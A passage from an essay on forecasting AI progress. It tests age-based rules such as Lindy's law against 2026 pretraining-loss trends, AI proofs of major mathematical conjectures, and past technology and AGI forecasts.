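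Measuring jumps in years is also a problem when the trend is fast. With computing power growing fivefold a year, a ten-year jump would mean a training run about ten million times larger than expected, and a hundred-year jump would mean a factor of 10⁷⁰. When Sempere suggested that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, someone replied that even a secret project costing a trillion dollars, ten thousand times more than the largest known ones, would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend. The true chance of a large jump by this measure is practically zero, regardless of how often bridges and explosives made such jumps. AI Impacts would not have counted a four-year jump, though one could still change the world.

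### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that allow a test of the definition. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that all AI companies should track how well their models predict text, and it gives OpenAI's own record for 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that they had not trained on.

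The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

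In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

By AI Impacts' definition, 2026 brought a faster trend but no discontinuity. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.13 in ten months, a drop that would have taken 5.9 years at the old rate. Subtracting the ten months, as AI Impacts does, puts OpenAI about five years ahead of its old trend, which is half of what AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. OpenAI also made this gain over several models, whereas AI Impacts compares each data point with the one before.

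The threshold is demanding for this measure. A ten-year jump would have been a sudden fall in loss of 0.22, roughly from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so a model could reach that range in one step and barely count as a moderate discontinuity. A hundred-year jump would need a fall of 2.2, which is impossible because loss can't go below zero.

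The five-year figure also depends on which earlier models define the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Measured against that nearly flat trend, the progress of 2026 could count as decades of progress. But GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 within about a year, and at that pace the progress of 2026 would take about a year and a half. Land speed records are ambiguous in the same way. The jet car raised their growth from 1.8 mph a year to 164, yet AI Impacts found no ten-year jumps when it compared the records with a single straight line, and four when it divided them into shorter trends.

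The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress. Ord worries that the whole curve's shape is a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

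### Other measures sped up at other times

If AI as a whole had jumped in early 2026, other measures should show it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that two indices of what finished models can do, ECI and MCI, show no break to match the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

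The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also changed pace, two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. After two years at that pace, the index was less than two years ahead of its old trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four measures sped up at around that time. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line.

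These measures can diverge because they capture different stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from that later stage. If so, the 2024 acceleration would not have shown up in loss, and the 2026 acceleration would not have shown up in ECI.

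In a late 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had one such change, so Anthropic may have been catching up with a method that OpenAI had used first.

Past trends give some reason to expect jumps and faster progress to occur together. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needs checking, but concluded that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new material raised it by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate. It then rose by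 5.7 degrees a year.

OpenAI's faster trend may not last as long. In *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR's analysis, gw (2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then used computing power it already had but had lacked a working method to use. If so, the rate should drop once OpenAI uses up the backlog. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

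The next few models should help distinguish between these accounts. Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. Lindy's law gives a ten-month-old trend a 63% chance of lasting another six months. But people are asking about this trend because it has just begun, so the formula is of little use here.

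## Mathematical conjectures before and after the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematical conjectures are good for checking whether a problem's age helps to predict when someone will solve it. A conjecture stays open until someone proves or disproves it, and the dates when it was posed and settled are usually on record. By contrast, forecasters can disagree about whether pretraining loss jumped, because they must first choose a trend and a threshold. In 2026, AI models settled several of the most famous conjectures.

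### How long conjectures stay open

The rate of 1 in 170 a year that Davidson used for conjectures comes from AI Impacts. According to *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020), the group listed conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians had proposed and resolved each one, and updated the list in 2020. It then drew a survival curve with the Kaplan-Meier method, which also uses conjectures that are still open. If 100 conjectures have lasted 50 years and mathematicians resolve one of them at that age, the curve drops by 1%. A conjecture that is 30 years old and still open counts among the survivors up to age 30 and then leaves the sample.

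An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits Bergal's data closely, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.6% a year. Lindy's law implies a hazard rate that falls with age. If half of all conjectures were resolved after 117 years, 25% would still be open after 351 years under Lindy's law, compared with 12.5% under a constant hazard rate. However, the two curves differ most at great ages, where there are few conjectures to compare. Bergal also warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and that very hard ones may be more famous.

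Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. They simulated records of conjectures under four kinds of time-to-proof distribution. The simplest that fitted was a constant 1% chance of proof each year, but the other three fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too few data to choose between the four.

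They also found a reason why lists of solved conjectures can mislead. Mathematicians have posed new conjectures at a rate growing by about 2% a year. If a is that growth rate and f(τ) is the true distribution of times to proof, the share of solved conjectures that took τ years is proportional to

e^(−aτ) × f(τ)

If a conjecture took 200 years to prove, people were posing conjectures about 55 times more slowly when it was posed than when it was proved. Long waits are therefore rare in the record even if waiting times truly follow a Pareto distribution.

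The Kaplan-Meier method avoids this problem by comparing each conjecture only with others that reached the same age, but it can't correct for the growing number of mathematicians. Conjectures have reached the age of 300 only in recent times, when far more people are working on mathematics, so the chance of a proof per mathematician may well fall with age while the chance per year stays level. Lindy's law may also hold for the much larger set of all questions that mathematicians ask, since most of the easy ones are answered before anyone names them. For famous conjectures, the evidence favours a constant hazard per calendar year.

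Hisano and Sornette wrote partly in response to a 2010 *New Scientist* article that used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. This problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%. A problem posed in 1971, as P versus NP was, has the same chance of being solved within 53 years if its chance of being solved is 1% a year. But by 2012, P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was 11%. P versus NP is still open.

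### Four conjectures in one year

The table shows the probability each rule gave at the start of 2026 that a conjecture would be solved within the year. The age column uses the T/(T+s) formula, with T counted from the year mathematicians first stated the conjecture.

| Conjecture | Stated | Chance in 2026 from age | Chance at 1/170 a year | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 0.6% | 0.6% | Proved, 20 November |
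| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 1.1% | 0.6% | Disproved, 19 July |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 1.2% | 0.6% | Disproved, 20 May |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 4% | 0.6% | Proved, 6 October |

Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture is that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The proof used algebraic number theory, which specialists hadn't expected to matter here.

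The Jacobian conjecture said that a map built from polynomials has an inverse that is also built from polynomials if a certain determinant of the map is a nonzero constant. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5.

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving a whole class of notoriously difficult problems. OpenAI released a proof with a certificate for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes a message in which she described the central construction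 as "some crazy recursive construction" and thought there might still be a more natural proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Nobody has yet written a version that people can follow. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages.

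Someone following the work on the Riemann hypothesis had more evidence than the problem's age. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve it, and Claude failed but found a related result. OpenAI's October release included a proof that all zeros of the zeta function have a real part of at most 7/8. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had only been able to rule out zeros in a thin region near real part 1, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. A forecaster who considered only the problem's age would have recorded no change until 20 November.

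### Multiplying the chances

Multiplying the four chances from the age column gives odds of about 1 in 30 million, but this does not show that the rule failed by that much.

One problem with multiplying the four conjectures' chances is that they were listed because they were solved. Suppose there are 400 well-known conjectures and each has a 1% chance of being solved each year. About four will be solved in an ordinary year. Whichever four they are, multiplying their chances gives 1 in 100 million, so the rule would seem to fail badly every year even if it were exactly right. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a similar complaint from the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce AI's successes and not its failures. They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

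The other reason is that the solutions weren't independent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* traces the company's October results to the internal model that had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, a month earlier. Alpöge used Claude models for both the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. One solution can also lead to another. After the unit distance result, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts.

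A common cause can make a cluster of solutions much more likely without changing the chance for any one problem by much. Suppose six problems each have a 1/170 chance of being solved in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 5% chance that a new tool arrives and gives each problem a one-in-three chance. Each problem then has a 2.2% chance overall. If the six were independent, the chance of at least two solutions in a year would be 0.7%. With the common cause it is 3.3%, almost five times as high. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A rule that uses only age could be right about each problem and still be badly wrong about how often several are solved together.

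### Lists that already existed

A fairer test starts with a list that someone drew up beforehand and counts everything on it, including the problems that stayed open.

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Grigori Perelman proved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003, so six were left at the start of 2026. By then the list had produced one solution in about 159 problem-years, close to Bergal's rate. At 1/170 a year per problem, the expected number of solutions in 2026 was 0.04. Counting each problem's age from 2000, which understates their ages, raises this to about 0.2.

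AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes. OpenAI solved Navier-Stokes on 8 September by proving that a smooth fluid driven by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time. Critics objected that a specially designed force exploits a loophole in the question. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a result without any force, though they had not yet released a crucial computer calculation. OpenAI also proved half of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the theory of the force that holds quarks together. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture remain open.

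If the six open Millennium Prize Problems were independent and each had a 1/170 chance of being solved in the year, the probability of two or more solutions was about 1 in 2,000. If the problems' ages are counted from 2000, the probability rises to about 1 in 50. A forecast of prizes would differ from a forecast of solutions, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two years of acceptance before awarding a prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute said it was looking forward to "the struggle to establish a rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann hypothesis.

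Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on a website. In August 2026 he picked the 68 open conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult for a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI models had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

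Bloom's whole collection changed much less. It had 565 solved and 652 open problems on 3 August. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) counts 576 solved and 645 open on 17 October.

| List | Open at the start | Period | Expected at 1/170 a year | Expected from age, at most | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clay problems | 6 | 2026 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 2 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | August to 29 October | 0.1 | 0.6 | 17 |
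| Whole Erdős collection | 652 | 3 August to 17 October | 0.8 | 4 | 11 |

The age-based figures for the two Erdős lists are calculated as if every problem dated from 1996, the year Erdős died. Most of the problems are older, so the true expected numbers are lower.

The eleven solutions in the last row came over two and a half months, a slightly slower rate than that of the 111 changes from "open" to "solved" that Bloom's site recorded between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI models were solving many of these problems. Some of those earlier changes only recorded old proofs that nobody had noticed. The October figure is probably too low, because the site's maintainers update statuses by hand and still listed five problems with finished Lean solutions as unresolved. We can therefore learn little about AI from this row, though it does show that the rate for famous conjectures doesn't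 carry over to obscure ones. The other two lists are much clearer, and both exceed the expected number by a factor of at least ten.

### Would another trial unit have done better?

All of these forecasts give each problem its own constant hazard rate, but in 2026 a few AI models raised the rate for thousands of problems at once. Counting years of human work instead of calendar years would hardly have helped, since the number of mathematicians grows slowly and did not grow unusually fast in 2026.

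Counting 1% increases in the computing power of the largest training run instead of years, as Davidson did for AGI, would have helped only a little. If computing power grows fivefold a year, 2026 adds about 160 such increases to the roughly 4,850 since 1956. The formula then gives a problem as old as the Riemann hypothesis a 3% chance of being solved that year, five times the chance based on its age in years, but the expected number of Clay solutions is still only about 0.2.

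Effort spent directly on a problem is a more promising unit. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours, and that they wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier-Stokes. A person talking at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to say that much. If mathematicians had already put 5,400 working years into the problem, the formula would give an even chance of success, compared with a few percent at most when applied to the problem's age.

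Nobody could have known in January how much effort was coming. OpenAI set its model on all six Clay problems on 1 September, after rumours that two had been solved, and one of its researchers, Noam Brown, said "We didn't expect it to solve any". Tokens from different models also aren't equivalent. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same budget of $300 a problem on the 68 Erdős conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. OpenAI's October results needed little effort by this measure. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at three hours of computing per result, very roughly $100 to $1,000.

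What would have worked better is to treat each attempt by an AI model as a trial and to keep count of the failures too. A few batches make this possible:

| Batch | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

The January row leaves out nine problems for which the model only found forgotten solutions. The October row counts only the 63% of OpenAI's 372 results that solve a problem completely. The rule of succession, applied to the January batch, predicts two or three solutions among the 353 problems in May, but there were nine. Applied to the May batch, it predicts 113 for October, but there were 234. Both forecasts were too low because the models were improving, but they were off by only a factor of two to four. A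 rate of 1/170 per problem per year predicts about three solutions from 4,000 problems in the six weeks before OpenAI's release.

This comparison is rough because the problems varied in difficulty. The two DeepMind batches consisted of Erdős problems, while OpenAI's covered most of mathematics. The comparison also required someone to publish the number of attempts, which companies often don't do. Before AI models could solve any open problems, a record of attempts was no use to a forecaster because it would have shown only failures.

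A forecaster could respond by restarting the clock when a new tool arrives, but that has a drawback too. P versus NP was 55 years old at the end of 2026, which gives it a 1.8% chance of being solved in 2027, but this figure doesn't account for the new tool. If the clock restarts on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI first set its model to work on the problem, only about three months have passed by early December, and the formula gives an 80% chance of a solution within a year. That figure is absurd for the reason Sevilla and Erdil gave about short records, and it doesn't account for the fact that the same model solved Navier-Stokes and failed on P versus NP.

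## Scoring the rules against past technology forecasts

The conjectures settled in 2026 show how badly a forecast based on age can do when a new tool speeds up work on many problems at once. Defenders of such forecasts often cite how frequently they come true over a long history. But the formula T/(T+s), called the age rule here, can appear to have a perfect hit rate for reasons unrelated to its ability to predict.

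### A test the age rule always passes

Take any record of events, such as the breakthroughs in a field, and pick a random moment between the first event and the last. Suppose the moment falls in a gap of L years, a fraction r of the way through. The wait is then rL years old and has (1−r)L years to go. The age rule gives a 25% chance that the next event comes within a third of the wait's present age. This forecast comes true if

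(1−r)L ≤ rL/3

which simplifies to r ≥ 3/4. The length of the gap has dropped out. A random moment falls in the last quarter of its gap 25% of the time, so the 25% forecasts come true 25% of the time.

The same holds for any other probability, as in Gott's argument. For example, the 50% forecasts come true when the moment falls in the second half of its gap.

The gaps can therefore be any length. Astral Codex Ten's list of AI landmarks has no entries between 1967 and 2010. Every 25% forecast made before the spring of 1999 would have been wrong, and every one made from then until 2010 would have been right. Overall, exactly 25% of the forecasts would have been right, and replacing the dates on the list with random numbers would not change that.

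A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 25% chance happen 25% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The proof shows that someone can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose breakthroughs came exactly ten years apart, and someone asked in each year between them whether another would come within three years. The age rule would give a 75% chance one year after a breakthrough, when the next was nine years away, and a 25% chance nine years after, when the next was one year away.

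That example also shows a limit of the proof, which covers forecasts with a fixed probability and a varying time span, such as "25% within a third of the present age". It doesn't cover questions with a fixed time span, such as "within three years", and the age rule can fail on those.

Gott's check of the shows running in New York in 1993 was almost no test of his rule. If theatres open shows at a steady pace, a single date falls at a random point in each show's run, so about 95% of his 95% intervals will be correct however long shows last. The result was some evidence that the pace was steady. Caves's bet on the old dogs was a better test because he and Gott gave different probabilities for the same events.

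### Five landmarks and three forecasters

The Brier score is one way to compare rival rules. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Alexander's list has landmarks in 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. For each year in between without a landmark, the question is whether the next one will come within three years. The answer is yes for ten of the 53 years. For each gap between landmarks, the table gives the sum of the squared errors for the age rule, for a forecaster who always says 19% (the share of yes answers), and for one who always says no.

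| Gap | Questions | Yes answers | Age rule | Always 19% | Always no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1967 to 2010 | 42 | 3 | 4.95 | 3.36 | 3 |
| 2010 to 2017 | 6 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.08 | 3 |
| 2017 to 2022 | 4 | 3 | 1.30 | 2.01 | 3 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 1 |
| All | 53 | 10 | 8.64 | 8.11 | 10 |
| Brier score | | | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.189 |

The age rule does better than always forecasting no landmark and slightly worse than always forecasting a 19% chance. It loses most in the long gap, because it kept predicting another landmark soon after 1967, and comes out ahead in the two short gaps at the end.

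The fixed 19% forecast has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1968 could have known the share of yes answers up to 2024. But the advantage is small, because any fixed forecast between 9% and 29% would have beaten the age rule. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for several events is a fairer comparison because it uses only what people knew at the time. With the count starting in 1956 and including each landmark as it arrives, the formula also scores 0.163, or 0.170 with their extra virtual success.

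The age rule's score for a gap depends only on the gap's length. If the same four gaps had come in the opposite order, with the 43-year gap last, the overall score would still be 0.163. So the result is no evidence that the rule detects acceleration in a field, although people often choose the rule because it gives weight to recent events.

Five landmarks are far too few to rank the forecasters. The ten yes answers come from only four events, because each landmark can turn the three questions before it from no to yes. Small changes to the list are enough to change the order:

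| List of landmarks | Age rule | Best constant | Always no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander's | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.189 |
| Deep learning dated 2012 instead of 2010 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.189 |
| Backpropagation (1986) added | 0.239 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| Only landmarks from 2010 on | 0.336 | 0.231 | 0.636 |

Dating deep learning from 2012 is enough to put the age rule ahead. With backpropagation added, the rule scores barely better than always answering no. In the last row, it scores worse than answering 50% to every question.

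### Forecasting when the forecast will improve

These rules can be used without guessing when AGI will arrive. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, forecast when people would gain a clear idea of how much progress remained. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes their comparison of AI to an aeroplane, in which they forecast when it starts "taxiing to the runway", before take-off. Davidson cites *Predicting AGI* for his advice to forecast the first clear signs of a Mars colony.

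Fallenstein and Mennen chose a Pareto distribution for the time until taxiing begins. They supported it with Laplace's rule for an unknown hazard rate, a link to stable distributions (the distributions that sums of many random quantities can approach, most of which have Pareto tails), and dimensional analysis.

A dimensional argument can lead to a Pareto distribution of waiting times. Let G(c) be the chance that a wait that has already lasted T will last until cT. A forecaster who knows of no natural time scale should give the same G(c) for every T. A wait that grows sixfold must double and then triple, so G(6) = G(2) × G(3), and the same holds for any other pair of factors. The smooth functions with this property are powers, G(c) = 1/c^α, which give the Pareto distribution. The argument doesn't fix the exponent α.

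They concluded that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to work on plans that produce results soon than a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, if α = 1 and the clock starts in 1956, the wait had lasted 57 years by the end of 2013. The median further wait is then 57 years, and the chance that taxiing begins within ten years is 15%. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives about 1%. Under the Pareto distribution, the chance that taxiing would begin by the end of 2026 was 19%.

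Whether it has begun depends on what counts as a clear idea. One sign would be that careful people give narrow ranges. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Counted from June 2026 to the end of each year, these dates are 1.5, 8.5 and 19.5 years away. The 75% date is therefore 13 times as far away as the 25% date, while under the age rule it is always nine times as far.

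On this evidence, Alexander can't yet tell whether the remaining work will take two years or twenty. He does have a view of what is missing, which is more than most people had in 2013. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough, and he discusses its remaining limitations. In 2025, Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagreed widely about the date.

There may also be no moment that everyone recognises. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near before working on its risks. It repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once. That comparison is about when to act, but forecasters also need to settle bets. They can't do that for an event without an agreed definition, so nobody can ever score the 2013 forecast properly.

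### What old technology forecasts got right

Vague wording also makes it hard for researchers to check old forecasts. Their methods differ so much that the hit rates they report range from 14% to 76%.

In a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called 100 innovations very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed these forecasts, which eight experts rated on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

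Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% of the innovations happened. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. If they meant that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations, they were badly overconfident. Giving each one a 90% chance would have earned a Brier score of 0.45, the same as predicting that none would happen. Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for Open Philanthropy, considers a milder reading but thinks the harsh one is right, because the book goes on to list 25 "less likely" possibilities with chances that he works out as roughly 17% to 83%.

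Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much better record. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system. The average score was 0.76, with partial credit for forecasts that were half right.

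Several of their choices raised that score. They left out statements too vague to judge and counted a technology as available even if no army had bought it. The list also includes opposing forecasts. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. The first forecast counts as a hit if somebody puts one on an aircraft, and the second does if nobody builds one.

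In sensing, computing and communication, 36 of 38 forecasts were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 in weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found a similar split, with about 80% right in computing and communication and less than half elsewhere. He suggested that computing had steady trends in cost and performance that forecasters in 1967 could already see and extend. If he is right, extending a measured trend, where one exists, should work better than forecasting from a date alone.

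Kott and Perconti also report much less success in a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead came true, and only 14% of those with longer horizons. But Fye and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026.

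Even an excellent forecaster would often fail that test. Suppose waits follow the age rule, and a forecaster always names the true median date. The chance that the event falls within 30% of the horizon around that date is 1/1.7 − 1/2.3, or 15%. If the event is instead equally likely to happen in any year it hasn't yet happened, the chance is 21%. So the 14% doesn't show that the forecasters were bad. If the dates really were that uncertain, people who knew the exact odds could have done no better.

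Muehlhauser had hoped such studies would show how far to trust long-range forecasts. He commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, that focused on long horizons and was preregistered. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) concludes that its results, like those of the earlier reviews, are hard to learn from, because forecasters seldom stated probabilities and many forecasts were too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that includes a machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that beats people at chess.

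He also points out that the reviews have no baseline. A forecaster can get a high hit rate by choosing easy questions. The political scientist Philip Tetlock could compare experts with random guessing because each question in his studies had a fixed set of answers, which lists of expected technologies lack. One small study comes close to having a baseline. In 1981 researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that half would happen and half wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

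All these lists contain only technologies that somebody forecast, so a hit rate of 76% doesn't show how many others took everyone by surprise. This omission matters most for sudden breakthroughs. Kott and Perconti call it perhaps their most serious limitation, and say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never comes.

### Ninety-five dates for AI

The longest record of forecasts about AI itself has a different weakness. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each to a single date, usually the forecaster's median or the middle of a range. Fifteen of the dates had already passed.

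Those 15 failures are weak evidence about anyone's forecasting skill. AGI can arrive only once, and until it does, every predicted date that passes is a failure, whatever method produced it. The number of failures therefore measures how many people gave early dates.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, with more than a third of the predictions in each group putting AI 16 to 25 years away. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column when making this comparison. The column they took to mean "expert" marked predictions that relied on expert authority, meaning someone's judgement without further reasons. The same people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same title, and noted that Grace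 could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups differ, but most still tend to name a date about twenty years ahead.

This habit amounts to a rule of its own. Someone who always says "twenty years", however long the wait has been, is treating AGI as having a constant yearly chance of about 3.4%. Under the age rule, the median moves away as the wait grows, from 14 years in 1970 to 56 in 2012. If 2026 counts as another year without AGI, the 70 years since 1956 give a rough test of the priors that can state a probability from the start:

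| Forecaster in 1956 | Chance of 70 years without AGI |
| --- | --- |
| Laplace's rule, counting years | 1.4% |
| Always "twenty years away" | 9% |
| Davidson's central inputs | 81% |

The long wait for AGI counts heavily against Laplace's rule, and moderately against the habit of predicting it in "twenty years". Davidson's figure looks best, but he chose his inputs in 2020, knowing that 64 of the 70 years had passed without AGI. The age rule isn't in the table because it gives no forecast at the start of the wait.

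Armstrong and Sotala separated two reasons why AI might take a long time: the steady work required, which project managers predict fairly well, and the need for new insights. They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs new insights, and remarked that its age suggested it probably wouldn't be solved soon. It was 153 years old then, and the age rule gave it an 8% chance of being solved within 14 years. Alpöge and Claude proved it 14 years later. The remark was still reasonable, because events with an 8% chance sometimes happen, and one case can't show that age was the wrong thing to look at.

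### The test Davidson proposed

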